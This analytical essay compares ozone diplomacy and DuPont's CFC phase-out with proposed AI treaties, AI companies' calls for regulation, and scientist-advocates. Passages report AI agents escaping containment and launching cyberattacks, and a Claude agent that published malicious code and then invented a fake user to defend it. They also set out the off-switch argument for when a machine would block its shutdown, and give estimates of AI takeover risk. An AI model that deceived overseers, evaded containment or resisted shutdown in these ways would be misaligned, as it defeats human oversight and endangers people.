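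Someone arguing that AI poses serious risks would have to make the insurance argument, because a similar table for AI would depend almost entirely on the disputed odds of catastrophe. The American figures still suggest looking for a country that is powerful enough to matter and would gain from restraint even if no other country followed.

### How a violation came to light

Members of the ozone treaty report their own figures, and a committee of ten countries reviews them. According to the Stimson Center, the committee mostly names countries that miss their targets and helps them catch up. This works when a government is struggling to comply, but it can't detect production that a government hides or doesn't know about.

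That happened with CFC-11, whose reported production had been close to zero since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in Nature that the amount in the air had been falling only about half as fast since 2012 as in the ten years before. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not easily explain the slowdown. Montzka's team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter, and other gases that arrived with the CFC-11 at their Hawaiian station suggested that the source was in eastern Asia.

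Matthew Rigby and colleagues narrowed down the source in 2019, also in Nature. They used stations on Jeju, in South Korea, and Hateruma, in Japan, which recorded spikes of CFC-11 whenever the wind blew from certain directions. They ran weather models backwards to trace where the air had come from. Emissions from eastern mainland China had been about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase accounted for at least 40 to 60% of the global rise. Researchers could not locate the source of the rest, partly because few stations stand downwind of other industrial regions.

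The Environmental Investigation Agency, a British campaign group, traced the gas to illegal production and use in China, where foam makers wanted it because it was cheap. The Chinese government acted against some producers, and by 2019 emissions had dropped sharply.

The case shows how much room for error the ozone problem allows. The gas itself was evidence of the violation, and because it spread around the world and lasted for decades, a scientist in Hawaii could measure it without anyone's permission. The violation was made public more than five years after it began, but the delay did little harm because the 13,000 tonnes involved equalled only about 4% of yearly CFC-11 emissions in the 1980s.

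### Draft treaties for AI

Aaron Scher is a colleague of Nate Soares at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence* (2025) lists the Montreal Protocol as a precedent, alongside treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. He cites them only to persuade skeptics that regulating AI development is not a crazy idea, and the Protocol supports that modest claim. He warns his audience not to conclude from them that an AI treaty would be "a super normal thing" or that anyone fully knows how to do it.

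Scher also points to differences between the two cases, such as the size of the industries. He puts the CFC market at about $10 billion when the treaty was signed and Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, at $4 trillion. These figures aren't comparable, because the first seems to be a year's sales and the second is the value of a company's shares. Nvidia's sales were about $130 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2025. Scher's spoken estimate that the AI industry is about one and a half orders of magnitude larger, or roughly thirty times, is more reasonable than those figures suggest.

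The fullest draft of an AI treaty is MIRI's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Most of its precedents come from arms control, but its rules on trade with countries outside the treaty work much like the Montreal Protocol's. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from a July workshop, Finke (2026) asks how such a treaty should end, a question other proposals mostly don't address.

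| | Montreal Protocol | MIRI's draft | Finke's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What members limit | Production and consumption of listed chemicals | Training runs above 10²⁴ operations, large groups of chips, some research | Computing power used to train a model |
| Treatment of outsiders | No trade in the chemicals or listed products | No AI chips without special approval; force as a last resort | Pressure to sign |
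| Changing the limits | Consensus or a double majority | Agency head at once for 30 days, then a majority of a 15-member council | A new body proposes conditions for loosening; members must agree |
| Checking | Members report their own figures | Inspectors, cameras, satellites, whistleblowers | Left to other proposals |
| Leaving | After four years, with a year's notice | A year's notice, and large groups of chips must go | Four months' notice, after extraordinary events |

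Finke takes the two-stage design from the ozone treaties. At Vienna in 1985, governments promised research and left the limits for later. Finke thinks AI moves too fast for that order, so the limits would come first, and members would then spend up to five years working out when they could safely relax them. This is a sensible use of the precedent, because the design still deals with uncertainty but no longer relies on having plenty of time.

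Of the Montreal Protocol's features, the power to adjust limits quickly transfers best to AI. Montreal's procedure takes about a year, since members must see a proposal six months before they meet and a decision takes another six months to become binding. If the computing power needed for a given result halves every eight months, as Ho and colleagues estimated, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have to fall to about 3.5 × 10²³ within a year to give the same protection. MIRI's draft lets the agency act the same day. Governments would give up much more power than they did for ozone, and the council includes all five permanent members of the UN Security Council without giving any of them a veto. It is hard to imagine the United States or China accepting that in anything like present conditions.

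The grace period and the fund matter less for AI, because few countries could build frontier systems. The others would want access to AI's benefits, and *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) found that the international agencies for nuclear energy and chemical weapons both attract members by helping them with peaceful uses. Countries that do have to stop would be hard to compensate, because nobody can price a superintelligence that a country agreed not to build. The ozone treaty's preamble, by contrast, describes the size of the necessary funds as "predictable", since engineers can price the conversion of a refrigerator factory.

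### Chips as a trade penalty

A ban on selling AI chips to countries outside a treaty could hurt them more than the ozone treaty's trade rules hurt non-members. A country with a decent chemical industry could build its own CFC plant, as India was doing. AI chips are much harder to make. Nvidia designs most of them, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures their key parts, and ASML in the Netherlands builds machines TSMC needs. Scher estimates that about three factories in the world produce the processing component, and that inspectors could track everything that leaves them.

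But the strength of this penalty depends on which countries join. If the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea joined, a middle-sized country outside would have almost nowhere else to get chips. If the United States stayed out, members would be threatening to withhold chips from the country whose companies design them. The penalty would affect China less than a middle-sized country but more than the United States. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, yet Finke still puts Chinese models only about seven months behind American ones. China has also responded by building up its own chip industry, which would weaken any later threat to withhold chips.

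A ban on new sales doesn't affect chips already sold. MIRI's draft would therefore give members 120 days to move any group of chips with more combined computing power than 16 Nvidia H100s into declared buildings. That might work for members, but a country that hadn't joined would keep its chips.

### Military value and the gain from cheating

A country that secretly made CFCs could sell some cheap foam, but it gained no power from its neighbours' decision to stop. A country that kept developing AI while others stopped might gain a decisive military or economic lead, and the lead would be greater the more rivals had given up.

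In Barrett's game, this can remove the tipping point that the trade ban creates. Suppose an outsider gains an extra 1 for each country that has stopped. With k other members, staying out now yields 9 + k, while joining still yields 2k − 2. Even with all nine others in, a country gets 18 outside and 16 inside, so joining is never the better choice. If the extra gain is only 0.5 per country, the tipping point returns, but at eight other members instead of six.

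An AI treaty is possible even if AI has military value, but its members must be able to impose a larger penalty. Much depends on whether the military advantage is decisive or only useful. Arms control treaties have restricted weapons with obvious military value, usually between rivals who could inspect each other and who each expected the other to match any build-up.

MIRI proposes a much larger penalty. Its draft would let members sabotage or bomb an AI project, in a member state or outside, if sanctions failed and there was credible evidence that somebody was trying to build superintelligence. Barrett's worry about credibility applies more strongly to this threat than to trade bans. A trade ban on one small country does its partners little harm, whereas attacking a data centre in a nuclear-armed state could lead to their own destruction, and that state's government would know it. Finke,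 by contrast, assumes that almost nothing material would bind the great powers and that they would comply mainly to protect their reputations. He notes that reputation matters most to a state that still expects to gain from trade with others, and a state with advanced AI might not.

### Detection without an atmosphere

Inspectors would have to detect a forbidden training run by looking for the things it needs, because it releases nothing distinctive into the air. Some of those things are conspicuous. One H100 chip draws about as much power as an average home, so Scher compares a data centre with 50,000 of them to a medium or large town. Satellites can see the buildings and the heat. Smaller sites are harder to spot, and Scher says he isn't sure about them.

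Finding a data centre doesn't reveal what its chips are being used for, because the same chips can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Scher suggests slowing the connections between groups of chips, since chips in a large training run must exchange updates constantly, while those only serving customers need to exchange very little data. Inspectors could also rerun a sample of the declared work to see whether the results match. He calls this research early-stage and thinks a ban on AI research would be even harder to verify.

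The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspections, and its history is a bad sign for any other treaty without them. Wasil and colleagues note that the secret Soviet weapons programme came to light only through defectors. They add that the United States rejected a proposed way of checking compliance because it might expose companies' secrets, an objection that AI companies would surely raise.

Detecting violations quickly matters as much as detecting them with certainty. A five-year delay in noticing some extra CFC-11 was tolerable, but a training run takes months, and if the result is dangerous, an accurate finding five years later is useless. The draft's short deadlines, such as access to a suspected site within 24 hours, are therefore essential, though they are also among the terms governments would most dislike.

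### A state that fears its own AI

Scher has a reply to much of this. A nuclear weapon gives its owner an advantage, but an uncontrollable superintelligence would kill its makers too, so a government that believes in the danger has no reason to cheat. If p is the chance that its own project ends in catastrophe, L the loss in that case and G the gain from success, it should hold back whenever

pL > (1 − p)G

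At a 10% chance of catastrophe, restraint is the better choice if the loss would be more than nine times the gain, and most governments would presumably count the death of their whole population as a larger loss than that. Such a government would have reason to stop even if others carried on, roughly as the United States did in 1987.

The reply depends on the government seeing its own project as dangerous, but a government can easily believe that superintelligence would be deadly in a rival's hands and manageable in its own. It also depends on the government not thinking it can stop just short of the danger. Scher compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, which is a good reason to brake early. But a government that thinks it can see the edge will want to get as close as possible, because the most powerful system that is still controllable is also the most valuable.

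The calculation changes if a rival will go ahead regardless. Suppose two countries each run a project with an independent 20% chance of catastrophe. If one stops, the total risk falls from 36% to 20%, but that country gives up the benefits of its project and still faces the remaining risk. If only the first project to succeed matters, stopping may not reduce the risk at all, and a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's could decide that racing is safer.

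If every major government feared the risk from AI, they would face a problem of assurance, in which each would be willing to stop if it could see that the others had. Good inspections might then be enough without heavy penalties. The ozone treaty had to attract governments that were much less worried about the danger than the United States was. India had reason to join even without fearing skin cancer, because the market for its CFCs was disappearing and others would pay for the alternative. With AI, a single powerful government that thinks the risk is exaggerated would be enough to restore the incentive to continue even if others stop, and nobody has yet proposed a penalty that is both credible and large enough to change that government's decision.

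## Substitutes and company interests

The ozone treaty's fund could pay for alternatives to CFCs only because a few chemical companies made them. The largest, DuPont, had lobbied against limits on CFCs for years before it supported a treaty. Its reasons for changing position matter for AI because the heads of the leading AI companies are now asking for limits too.

### How DuPont changed sides

In the mid-1970s DuPont, which sold CFCs under the name Freon, had more than half of American production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. When Molina and Rowland presented their theory to American chemists in autumn 1974, the industry attacked it. Stephen Andersen, who later co-chaired the treaty's technology panel, told the Future of Life Institute that the press took notice because of the attack. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) reports that DuPont asked Congress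 to wait two or three years for more research, and warned that businesses connected with CFCs employed 200,000 Americans.

In a June 1975 New York Times advertisement, DuPont said it was "prepared to stop production of the offending compounds" if "reputable evidence" showed that CFCs caused a health hazard by depleting ozone. The advertisement didn't specify who would judge the evidence. *Lessons from Ozone*, an essay on the episode, suggests that DuPont never expected anyone to meet its conditions. Two weeks after the advertisement, a trade magazine quoted the company's chairman, Irving Shapiro, calling the theory "a load of rubbish". Both quotations come from Greenpeace's *Du Pont*, a hostile case study. The second seems inconsistent with Maxwell and Briscoe's portrait of Shapiro as someone who preferred helping to write environmental laws to fighting them.

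By the late 1970s, DuPont's chemists had found several replacements for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. In the early 1980s, forecasts of ozone loss were falling and the Reagan administration had little interest in new rules, so the company stopped paying for the research. Richard Heckert, a later chairman, wrote that the substitutes "could never hope to compete" on price. He was probably right, so only governments could create a market for them.

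In June 1986 two DuPont scientists, Joe Steed and Mack McFarland, ran the standard models with newer production figures. CFC use was growing again, and almost every scenario showed significant ozone loss. That September DuPont publicly supported international limits, but it wanted to hold production at about its existing level. When American regulators proposed a phase-out within ten years, DuPont preferred 20 to 30 years.

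On 4 March 1988 Heckert told senators that the evidence did "not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". The Ozone Trends Panel, whose only industry member was McFarland, reported eleven days later. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would stop making CFCs.

DuPont continued to argue about the date of the CFC phase-out. In January 1990 it testified that a phase-out by July 1996 would cause "severe economic and social disruption", according to the Cry Wolf Project, which collects industry warnings. By 1991 the company's executives were urging the government to speed up the phase-out. Rich countries ended nearly all production six months before July 1996, and Andersen says most consumers never noticed.

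### Evidence, regulation or profit

DuPont says it followed the science. One executive told Congress that nobody discussed the financial effects during the week of the 1988 decision. The timing supports him, since the company reversed its position within three weeks and the only obvious new fact was the panel's report. But Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the decisive change came in 1986, when scientists still disagreed about what caused the ozone hole. By then, DuPont had mainly learned how fast production was growing.

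DuPont also expected regulation. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, had sued the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) in 1984 to make it act on CFCs, and the settlement set a deadline for a decision. EPA officials were publicly arguing for an immediate 85% cut. Steed and the director of the industry's lobby group thought strict American rules were inevitable unless companies moved first. DuPont was wary of acting alone because American producers had lost an estimated 20% of the world market through the aerosol ban, while European companies went on selling CFCs for spray cans. A treaty would bind the European companies too.

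DuPont also had a financial reason to replace CFCs, which had become a cheap bulk product with poor margins. It expected the substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, and making them took factories costing hundreds of millions of dollars, which would keep small competitors out. Refrigerator makers could accept the higher price because the gas was a tiny part of the cost of a refrigerator. A DuPont manager later said in MIT Sloan Management Review's *Why It Pays to Become a Rule Maker* that in this industry "you make money at the beginning and the end of a life cycle".

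Profit can't be the whole explanation, because the substitutes would also have been expensive in 1980, when DuPont organised the lobby group to fight new EPA rules. European producers stood to gain from substitutes in much the same way, but their governments weren't threatening to regulate them, and in 1987 they would accept only limits that left room for growth. This suggests that the threat of regulation started DuPont's change of mind and the prospect of profit made it easier. The comparison isn't perfect, since the Europeans also suspected that DuPont had a secret lead in substitutes.

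DuPont could afford to be wrong because CFCs were a small part of its business. One of its managers put world sales of CFCs at $3 billion. A quarter share of that would be $750 million, or between 2 and 3% of DuPont's total sales of about $30 billion. DuPont did turn out to be partly wrong. In January 1988 AT&T announced that a solvent made from orange and lemon peel could do half the electronics cleaning then done with CFCs. Other electronics firms switched to water or found ways to skip the cleaning. These changes destroyed the most profitable part of DuPont's remaining CFC business, and Congress taxed some of the extra profit on the rest.

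The first substitutes also had problems. HCFCs still contain chlorine, though one of them does less than 2% of the damage of the CFC it replaced. DuPont planned to meet up to 40% of the former demand for CFCs with HCFCs until Congress restricted them in 1990. HFCs contain no chlorine, but some are greenhouse gases thousands of times more powerful than carbon dioxide, which led to the treaty's 2016 amendment. By then companies were selling another generation of refrigerants. The Intercept (2018) reported that Chemours, a DuPont spin-off, had asked the EPA for help against makers of natural alternatives.

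### Why oil companies fought on

Exxon's scientists understood global warming early. Geoffrey Supran and colleagues showed in Science in 2023 that most of the company's internal forecasts from 1977 to 2003 were accurate. Exxon publicly stressed the uncertainties for decades and helped fight the Kyoto Protocol through the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group.

For DuPont, giving up CFCs meant selling a different fluorine compound to the same customers. An oil company's main assets are its reserves and its skill at finding more, and neither is much use for making solar panels. In the 1970s Exxon owned a solar business and employed the chemist who built an early rechargeable lithium battery, but it gave up both lines of work in the 1980s. Nearly all of its business was oil. Maxwell and Briscoe add that the cost of replacing CFCs was spread over many users, while the cost of preventing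 climate change falls heavily on particular industries, which gives them a strong reason to resist.

### What would replace frontier AI?

Industries replaced CFCs in many different ways. Andersen counts 240 industry sectors that used ozone-depleting chemicals, and each needed its own solution. McDonald's, for instance, replaced foam hamburger boxes with cardboard. It makes sense to look for AI substitutes in the same way, one use at a time.

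For some uses, a narrow system, built for one kind of task, is already the better product. Biologists, for example, predict protein shapes with a program that can do little else. Narrow systems could probably also handle much of translation, weather forecasting and medical imaging. But they are a poor replacement for a general model that can take on whatever an office needs that day, because customers pay for its generality.

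In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen and colleagues proposed a more ambitious design, a non-agentic "Scientist AI" that would have no goals of its own and take no actions in the world. One part would generate theories to explain the available data, and another would use those theories to answer questions, giving each answer a probability. A researcher could ask how likely a drug is to work. An operator could ask how likely an AI agent's next action is to cause serious harm, and block the action if the probability was too high.

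Such a system might serve many scientists well, but it would not give most businesses what AI companies hope to sell them. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic has boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion, about a quarter of the world's yearly economic output. It's hard to see how a company could earn anything like that by answering questions. The figure makes sense only if AI does a large share of the work people are now paid for, and that requires agents.

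A Scientist AI would also be easy to convert into an agent. Someone could pair it with a program that repeatedly queries it for the action that would best achieve a goal and carries out each answer. No change that simple would turn a refrigerator full of HFCs into a source of CFCs.

The plan to use Scientist AI as a check on agents is more promising commercially, because a bank that lets agents move money would have good reason to pay for such a check. But Scientist AI would then be an accessory to the dangerous product, like a filter on a chimney, and it would help only if its estimates stayed accurate for agents that may be more capable than it is.

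Dario Amodei wants to keep selling general AI but build it more carefully. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes a "Race to the Top", in which safer practices attract staff and customers and so push competitors to adopt them. General AI built this way is closer to an HCFC than to an orange-peel solvent, because it belongs to the same family as the dangerous product and people disagree about whether the remaining danger is acceptable.

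### Companies that warn and build

In *Is AI digital coal?*, Steffen (2026) thinks the comparison between AI and fossil fuels fails here, because no oil company in 1972 would have boasted that its product would melt the ice caps. He suspects that some people in AI describe the worst cases to make their own work seem more important. That may be true of some of them, but it explains why they talk about danger better than why they ask for legal limits.

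Amodei made such a request on 12 September 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons for slowing down: AI was increasingly helping to build the next AI, and the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He thought that spending even an extra year or two on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk. Within nine hours, the four largest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

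On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside each company, and would let the government block dangerous training or releases. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to improve the next one. Anthropic itself would try a 14-day wait. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

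Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). The effect is small because Anthropic put off one training run but continued its other research.

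Waiting periods would cause longer delays. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even the 126-day delay from a 60-day wait is well short of Amodei's year or two. All these numbers depend on one model of a process that nobody has yet seen, but the shortfall has a simple explanation. While the newest AI model is held back, researchers carry on with the previous one, which is nearly as good.

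Investors don't seem to have seen the delay as a sacrifice. Anthropic's shares, listed less than two weeks earlier, rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. But one morning's trading is weak evidence, and the delay was only part of the news.

### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and still co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. He argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, while the many businesses building small custom models can't (VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*). In September he had told AI companies to slow down if they wanted to, but to stop asking for a waiver of competition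 law "so you can form a cartel" (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*).

The ozone case gives him some support. DuPont's executives knew that limits on supply would raise prices. The large producers gained from the treaty, while small ones, many of them in developing countries, lost their CFC business and couldn't easily move into substitutes. Yet the treaty worked. If a company profits from a rule, that is a reason to read the rule carefully, but it doesn't show the rule is bad.

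Amodei's proposal looks better than Sacks suggests. It concerns frontier models, so most small custom models would be exempt if legislators set the threshold sensibly. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that obeying the law should not protect companies from being sued and that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, whereas a company seeking to protect itself would normally ask for the opposite.

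Sacks advises AI companies to slow down without being asked, but competition makes this difficult. In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of AI companies describe "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone. DuPont had a similar concern, and backed the Montreal Protocol only after American officials assured it that European producers would gain no advantage. Sacks's worry about cartels is still reasonable, since rivals who agree to produce less can usually charge more. That is a good argument for having governments set the pace, with outsiders checking it.

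### Which company do they resemble?

| | DuPont, 1975 | DuPont, late March 1988 | Exxon, 1990s | Anthropic and OpenAI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public view of the danger | Unproven | Established | Doubtful | Serious and possibly near |
| Share of the business at stake | Small | 2 to 3% | Nearly all | Nearly all |
| A substitute to sell | None ready | Yes | None it wanted | None |
| Request to governments | Wait for more research | An orderly phase-out | No binding limits | Binding limits, but no halt |

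The closest of these precedents is DuPont in the autumn of 1986, though even it does not fit well. DuPont accepted that unlimited growth was dangerous and wanted limits that would also bind its rivals, and it went on producing. But it expected a better business once the limits were in place. Anthropic and OpenAI have no such prospect, and in that respect they are closer to Exxon. They would probably support rules that slow everyone equally and resist rules that end the product. Amodei already calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Google and Microsoft could better afford to give up frontier AI because they earn most of their money elsewhere.

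Amodei also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody can build AI safely. DuPont made much the same promise in 1975 and took almost thirteen years to act on it. Less than three weeks before it acted, its chairman still told senators that the evidence was insufficient. DuPont acted because of a report by outside scientists who had the data and no commercial interest in CFCs. Evaluators inside AI companies could serve the same purpose, provided they are free to publish and the company has said in advance what finding would make it stop.

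## Scientists who became advocates: atmospheric researchers and AI pioneers

Many of the best-known people warning about AI helped to build it, and AI risk proponents often treat this as a reason to listen to them. The scientists whose report changed DuPont's mind in 1988 had not invented or sold CFCs. The chemists who warned about CFCs had a different kind of authority, which came from a result that other people could check.

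### Rowland and Molina

Mario Molina had just finished his doctorate when he picked CFCs from a short list of research topics. The subject was slightly outside both his and Sherwood Rowland's expertise. Stephen Andersen told the Future of Life Institute that when Rowland's wife asked one evening how the work was going, Rowland answered that it was going very well, "but I think the earth is ending".

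Andersen thinks Rowland became an activist when he called for a ban on CFCs in hairspray and deodorant. The call went only slightly beyond the chemistry. Anyone who accepted that CFCs destroy ozone and knew of alternatives such as stick deodorant could see the case for a ban.

Rowland faced a backlash for his advocacy. One aerosol executive suggested in a trade magazine that the KGB had orchestrated the criticism of CFCs, and for about a decade few chemistry departments invited Rowland to lecture. Even so, the National Academy of Sciences elected him in 1978, and he later led the American Association for the Advancement of Science. In 1995 he and Molina shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry with Paul Crutzen, who had shown how nitrogen oxides destroy ozone. The Nobel committee honoured their research on how ozone forms and breaks down, and so endorsed the finding that industry had attacked.

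James Lovelock, a British inventor and a more senior expert, had already looked at CFCs and seen no problem. He built an instrument sensitive enough to detect them, took it on a voyage almost to the Antarctic, and found them all along the route. Susan Solomon recalls that he dismissed any hazard in his paper because the gases were not toxic. Lovelock knew as much as anyone about measuring CFCs in air, and his measurements were right, but he was wrong about the hazard, which he hadn't studied.

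### Hansen, Schneider and Solomon

James Hansen's 1988 testimony to the Senate also drew on his own research. That year he published temperature forecasts for three emissions paths, which anyone could later compare with measurements. The world has warmed a little less than in his middle forecast, partly because his model was too sensitive to carbon dioxide.

Other climate scientists mostly objected to Hansen's confidence. In 1989 the journal Science ran a news article headlined "Hansen vs. the World on the Greenhouse Threat". Many of his colleagues expected warming but didn't think the evidence yet showed that it had begun. The IPCC was nearly as cautious in 1990. Hansen turned out to be right, though his colleagues had good reasons for their doubts.

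In 2006 Hansen accused NASA officials of trying to control what he said in public. Police later arrested him at several protests against coal and oil projects, and in 2013 he left NASA to campaign full time. He also became one of the world's most famous climate scientists.

In a 1989 interview with Discover magazine, Stephen Schneider, a climatologist at the National Center for Atmospheric Research, described the problem facing scientists who become advocates. He said scientists should tell the whole truth, including all their doubts, but those who also want to prevent a disaster need press coverage, and journalists prefer frightening scenarios to doubts. Schneider said each scientist has to decide on the right balance between being effective and being honest, and added, "I hope that means being both." For years, opponents quoted the passage without its last sentence as proof that climate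 scientists exaggerate.

Schneider's solution was to use short metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and to give the details in longer articles and books. This is reasonable, but what happened to his quotation shows its weakness, since most people see only the short version.

Solomon was more reserved. She co-chaired the IPCC's 2007 volume on physical science, and when reporters at its launch asked what governments should do, she declined to answer, calling that a choice for society. She thought scientists were most useful when they kept to their expertise. By 2023 she was telling Drollette that people shouldn't wait for politicians, because the energy supply would change only "if the public demands it and supports it". A year later she told the MIT Energy Initiative that the world had to start moving toward net zero within ten years to have any chance of keeping warming below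 two degrees. She still hesitated to criticise all fossil fuel companies alike, since some seemed more serious about changing.

She may not have changed her mind. In 2007 she presented an assessment for the IPCC, and in the later interviews she spoke for herself. Keeping the two roles apart makes it harder for critics to dismiss an assessment as campaigning. Yoshua Bengio, by contrast, leads both of the main international assessments of AI while also campaigning.

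### The AI pioneers

Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for their work on deep learning, the method behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn that AI could lead to catastrophe, while LeCun thinks this is nonsense.

Hinton left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that in Toronto in November 2026, he admitted that he and his colleagues had always assumed it would be a good thing if neural networks became more intelligent than people. He compared people trying to supervise such a system to a five-year-old supervising "an extremely tough adult". The comparison explains his fear well, but it isn't a finding. Hinton's Nobel Prize in physics was for helping to make neural networks possible, so unlike Rowland's prize, it isn't evidence that his warning is right.

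Sources give different figures for Hinton's estimate of the odds. Grey and Segerie list it as 10 to 20%, while *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) gives 50%. Both figures come from Hinton, who explained in 2024 that his own impression was above 50% but that he lowered it because other well-informed people saw less danger.

In an open letter of 8 October, *Bengio: 'If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies'* (2026), Bengio writes that he long played down colleagues' warnings because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm, until ChatGPT changed his mind. He now thinks that safety work inside the companies does too little to slow the race, and asks researchers who put safety first to leave. He grants that there are real reasons to stay, such as access to information that outsiders don't have. A harder problem for his advice is that if the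 most cautious people leave, less cautious people will make the decisions.

His admission makes him more believable in one way, because he gave up a comfortable belief. But it also shows that a pioneer can misjudge the dangers of his own field for years, for reasons that have little to do with evidence.

Bengio also has an interest in the outcome. He runs LawZero, a non-profit that is trying to build safer AI. It had raised $30 million by its launch (Fortune, 2025), and in October 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million. In his letter, he tells researchers that organisations like his lack "time, and people like you", so the letter is partly an attempt to recruit them. He could presumably have earned far more at an AI company, but he hasn't suffered for his advocacy as Rowland did.

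Evidence can test some of Bengio's claims. In February 2026 he told a reporter that several of his concerns, including AI systems that deceive people or cheat on tests, had been "only theoretical until this year", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In September he told the UN that AI agents had escaped their containment and launched cyberattacks, according to *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*. His case would be weaker if models had become more capable without doing such things. This behaviour supports his case, but doesn't show that catastrophe will follow.

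Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, comes closest to having a published result behind his warning. He co-wrote the textbook that many AI researchers learned from. In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, he argued that the field, including his textbook, had made a basic mistake by designing machines to pursue fixed objectives. In the 2017 paper *The Off-Switch Game*, he and three colleagues had shown why this matters.

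Suppose a machine is considering an action whose value to its owner is U, and it doesn't know whether U is positive or negative. If it acts at once, it expects to achieve E[U], the average over the possibilities. If it switches itself off, it achieves 0. Or it can wait and let the owner switch it off whenever U is negative. It then expects

E[max(U, 0)]

which is never less than either of the others. For example, if U is equally likely to be +10 or −8, acting at once is worth 1 on average and waiting is worth 5. An uncertain machine therefore has a reason to leave its off switch alone. A machine that is sure of U gains nothing by waiting. If it also thinks the owner might switch it off by mistake, it does better to prevent that.

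Anyone can check this proof, unlike a percentage. But it concerns an idealised machine and an owner who always knows what is good for them. Experiments would have to show whether a language model behaves like that machine.

LeCun puts the risk below 0.01%, according to Grey and Segerie. He argues that intelligence doesn't bring a desire to dominate, and that engineers will make AI safe step by step, as they did with jet engines. He also thinks language models are a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence. In an October 2024 post listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), he said that reaching it would take "several years if not a decade". The evidence so far is against this last part of his view, but the rest could still be right, because a very capable system could still be easy to control. LeCun has an interest too, since he left Meta to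 found a company developing an alternative to language models.

### Christiano and Coxon

Paul Christiano is younger than the Turing laureates, but he also helped to make current AI possible. At OpenAI he worked on reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he opened his lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by saying there was "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He thinks the odds are "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. By a takeover he means that AI systems pursue their own goals and decide what happens on Earth, while people who object are as powerless as one person trying to stop the American military. He thinks many people would probably die, but he doesn't equate a takeover with extinction.

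Part of Christiano's warning comes from his research. A model trained on ratings learns to get high ratings, and it can do so by fooling the raters. In one of his examples, a Claude agent published malicious code during a safety test. When a human maintainer objected, the agent invented a second user to argue that the code was fine. This kind of cheating is well documented, but the warning that it could lead to a takeover within three years rests on Christiano's judgment.

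His forecast has a date, so it looks easy to test. But suppose a listener considers Christiano's 50% and a sceptic's 1% equally likely to be the right estimate. If companies carry on at full speed and nobody has seen a takeover by November 2029, the listener's confidence in Christiano should fall from 50% to

0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.99) ≈ 34%

Three uneventful years would therefore weaken his case without refuting it, but if he is right, the proof will come too late to be useful.

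Christiano also sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, though he says he speaks as a private citizen. He wants companies to stop improving their training algorithms until they can protect the algorithms from theft, and he admits few people share this view (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*).

Jacob Coxon is an early-career researcher, not a pioneer. The Brussels Times' *They're 'playing with our lives'* (2026) reports that he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, aged 27, after three years of research on training models there and at OpenAI. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Andy Revkin, a veteran climate journalist, shared the warning with his readers in *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (2026) and listed runaway AI alongside global warming as an important problem.

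Coxon claimed that AI could kill everyone and that the people building it believe this themselves. His opinion on the first claim counts for no more than that of other researchers, but he was well placed to know what the people building AI believe.

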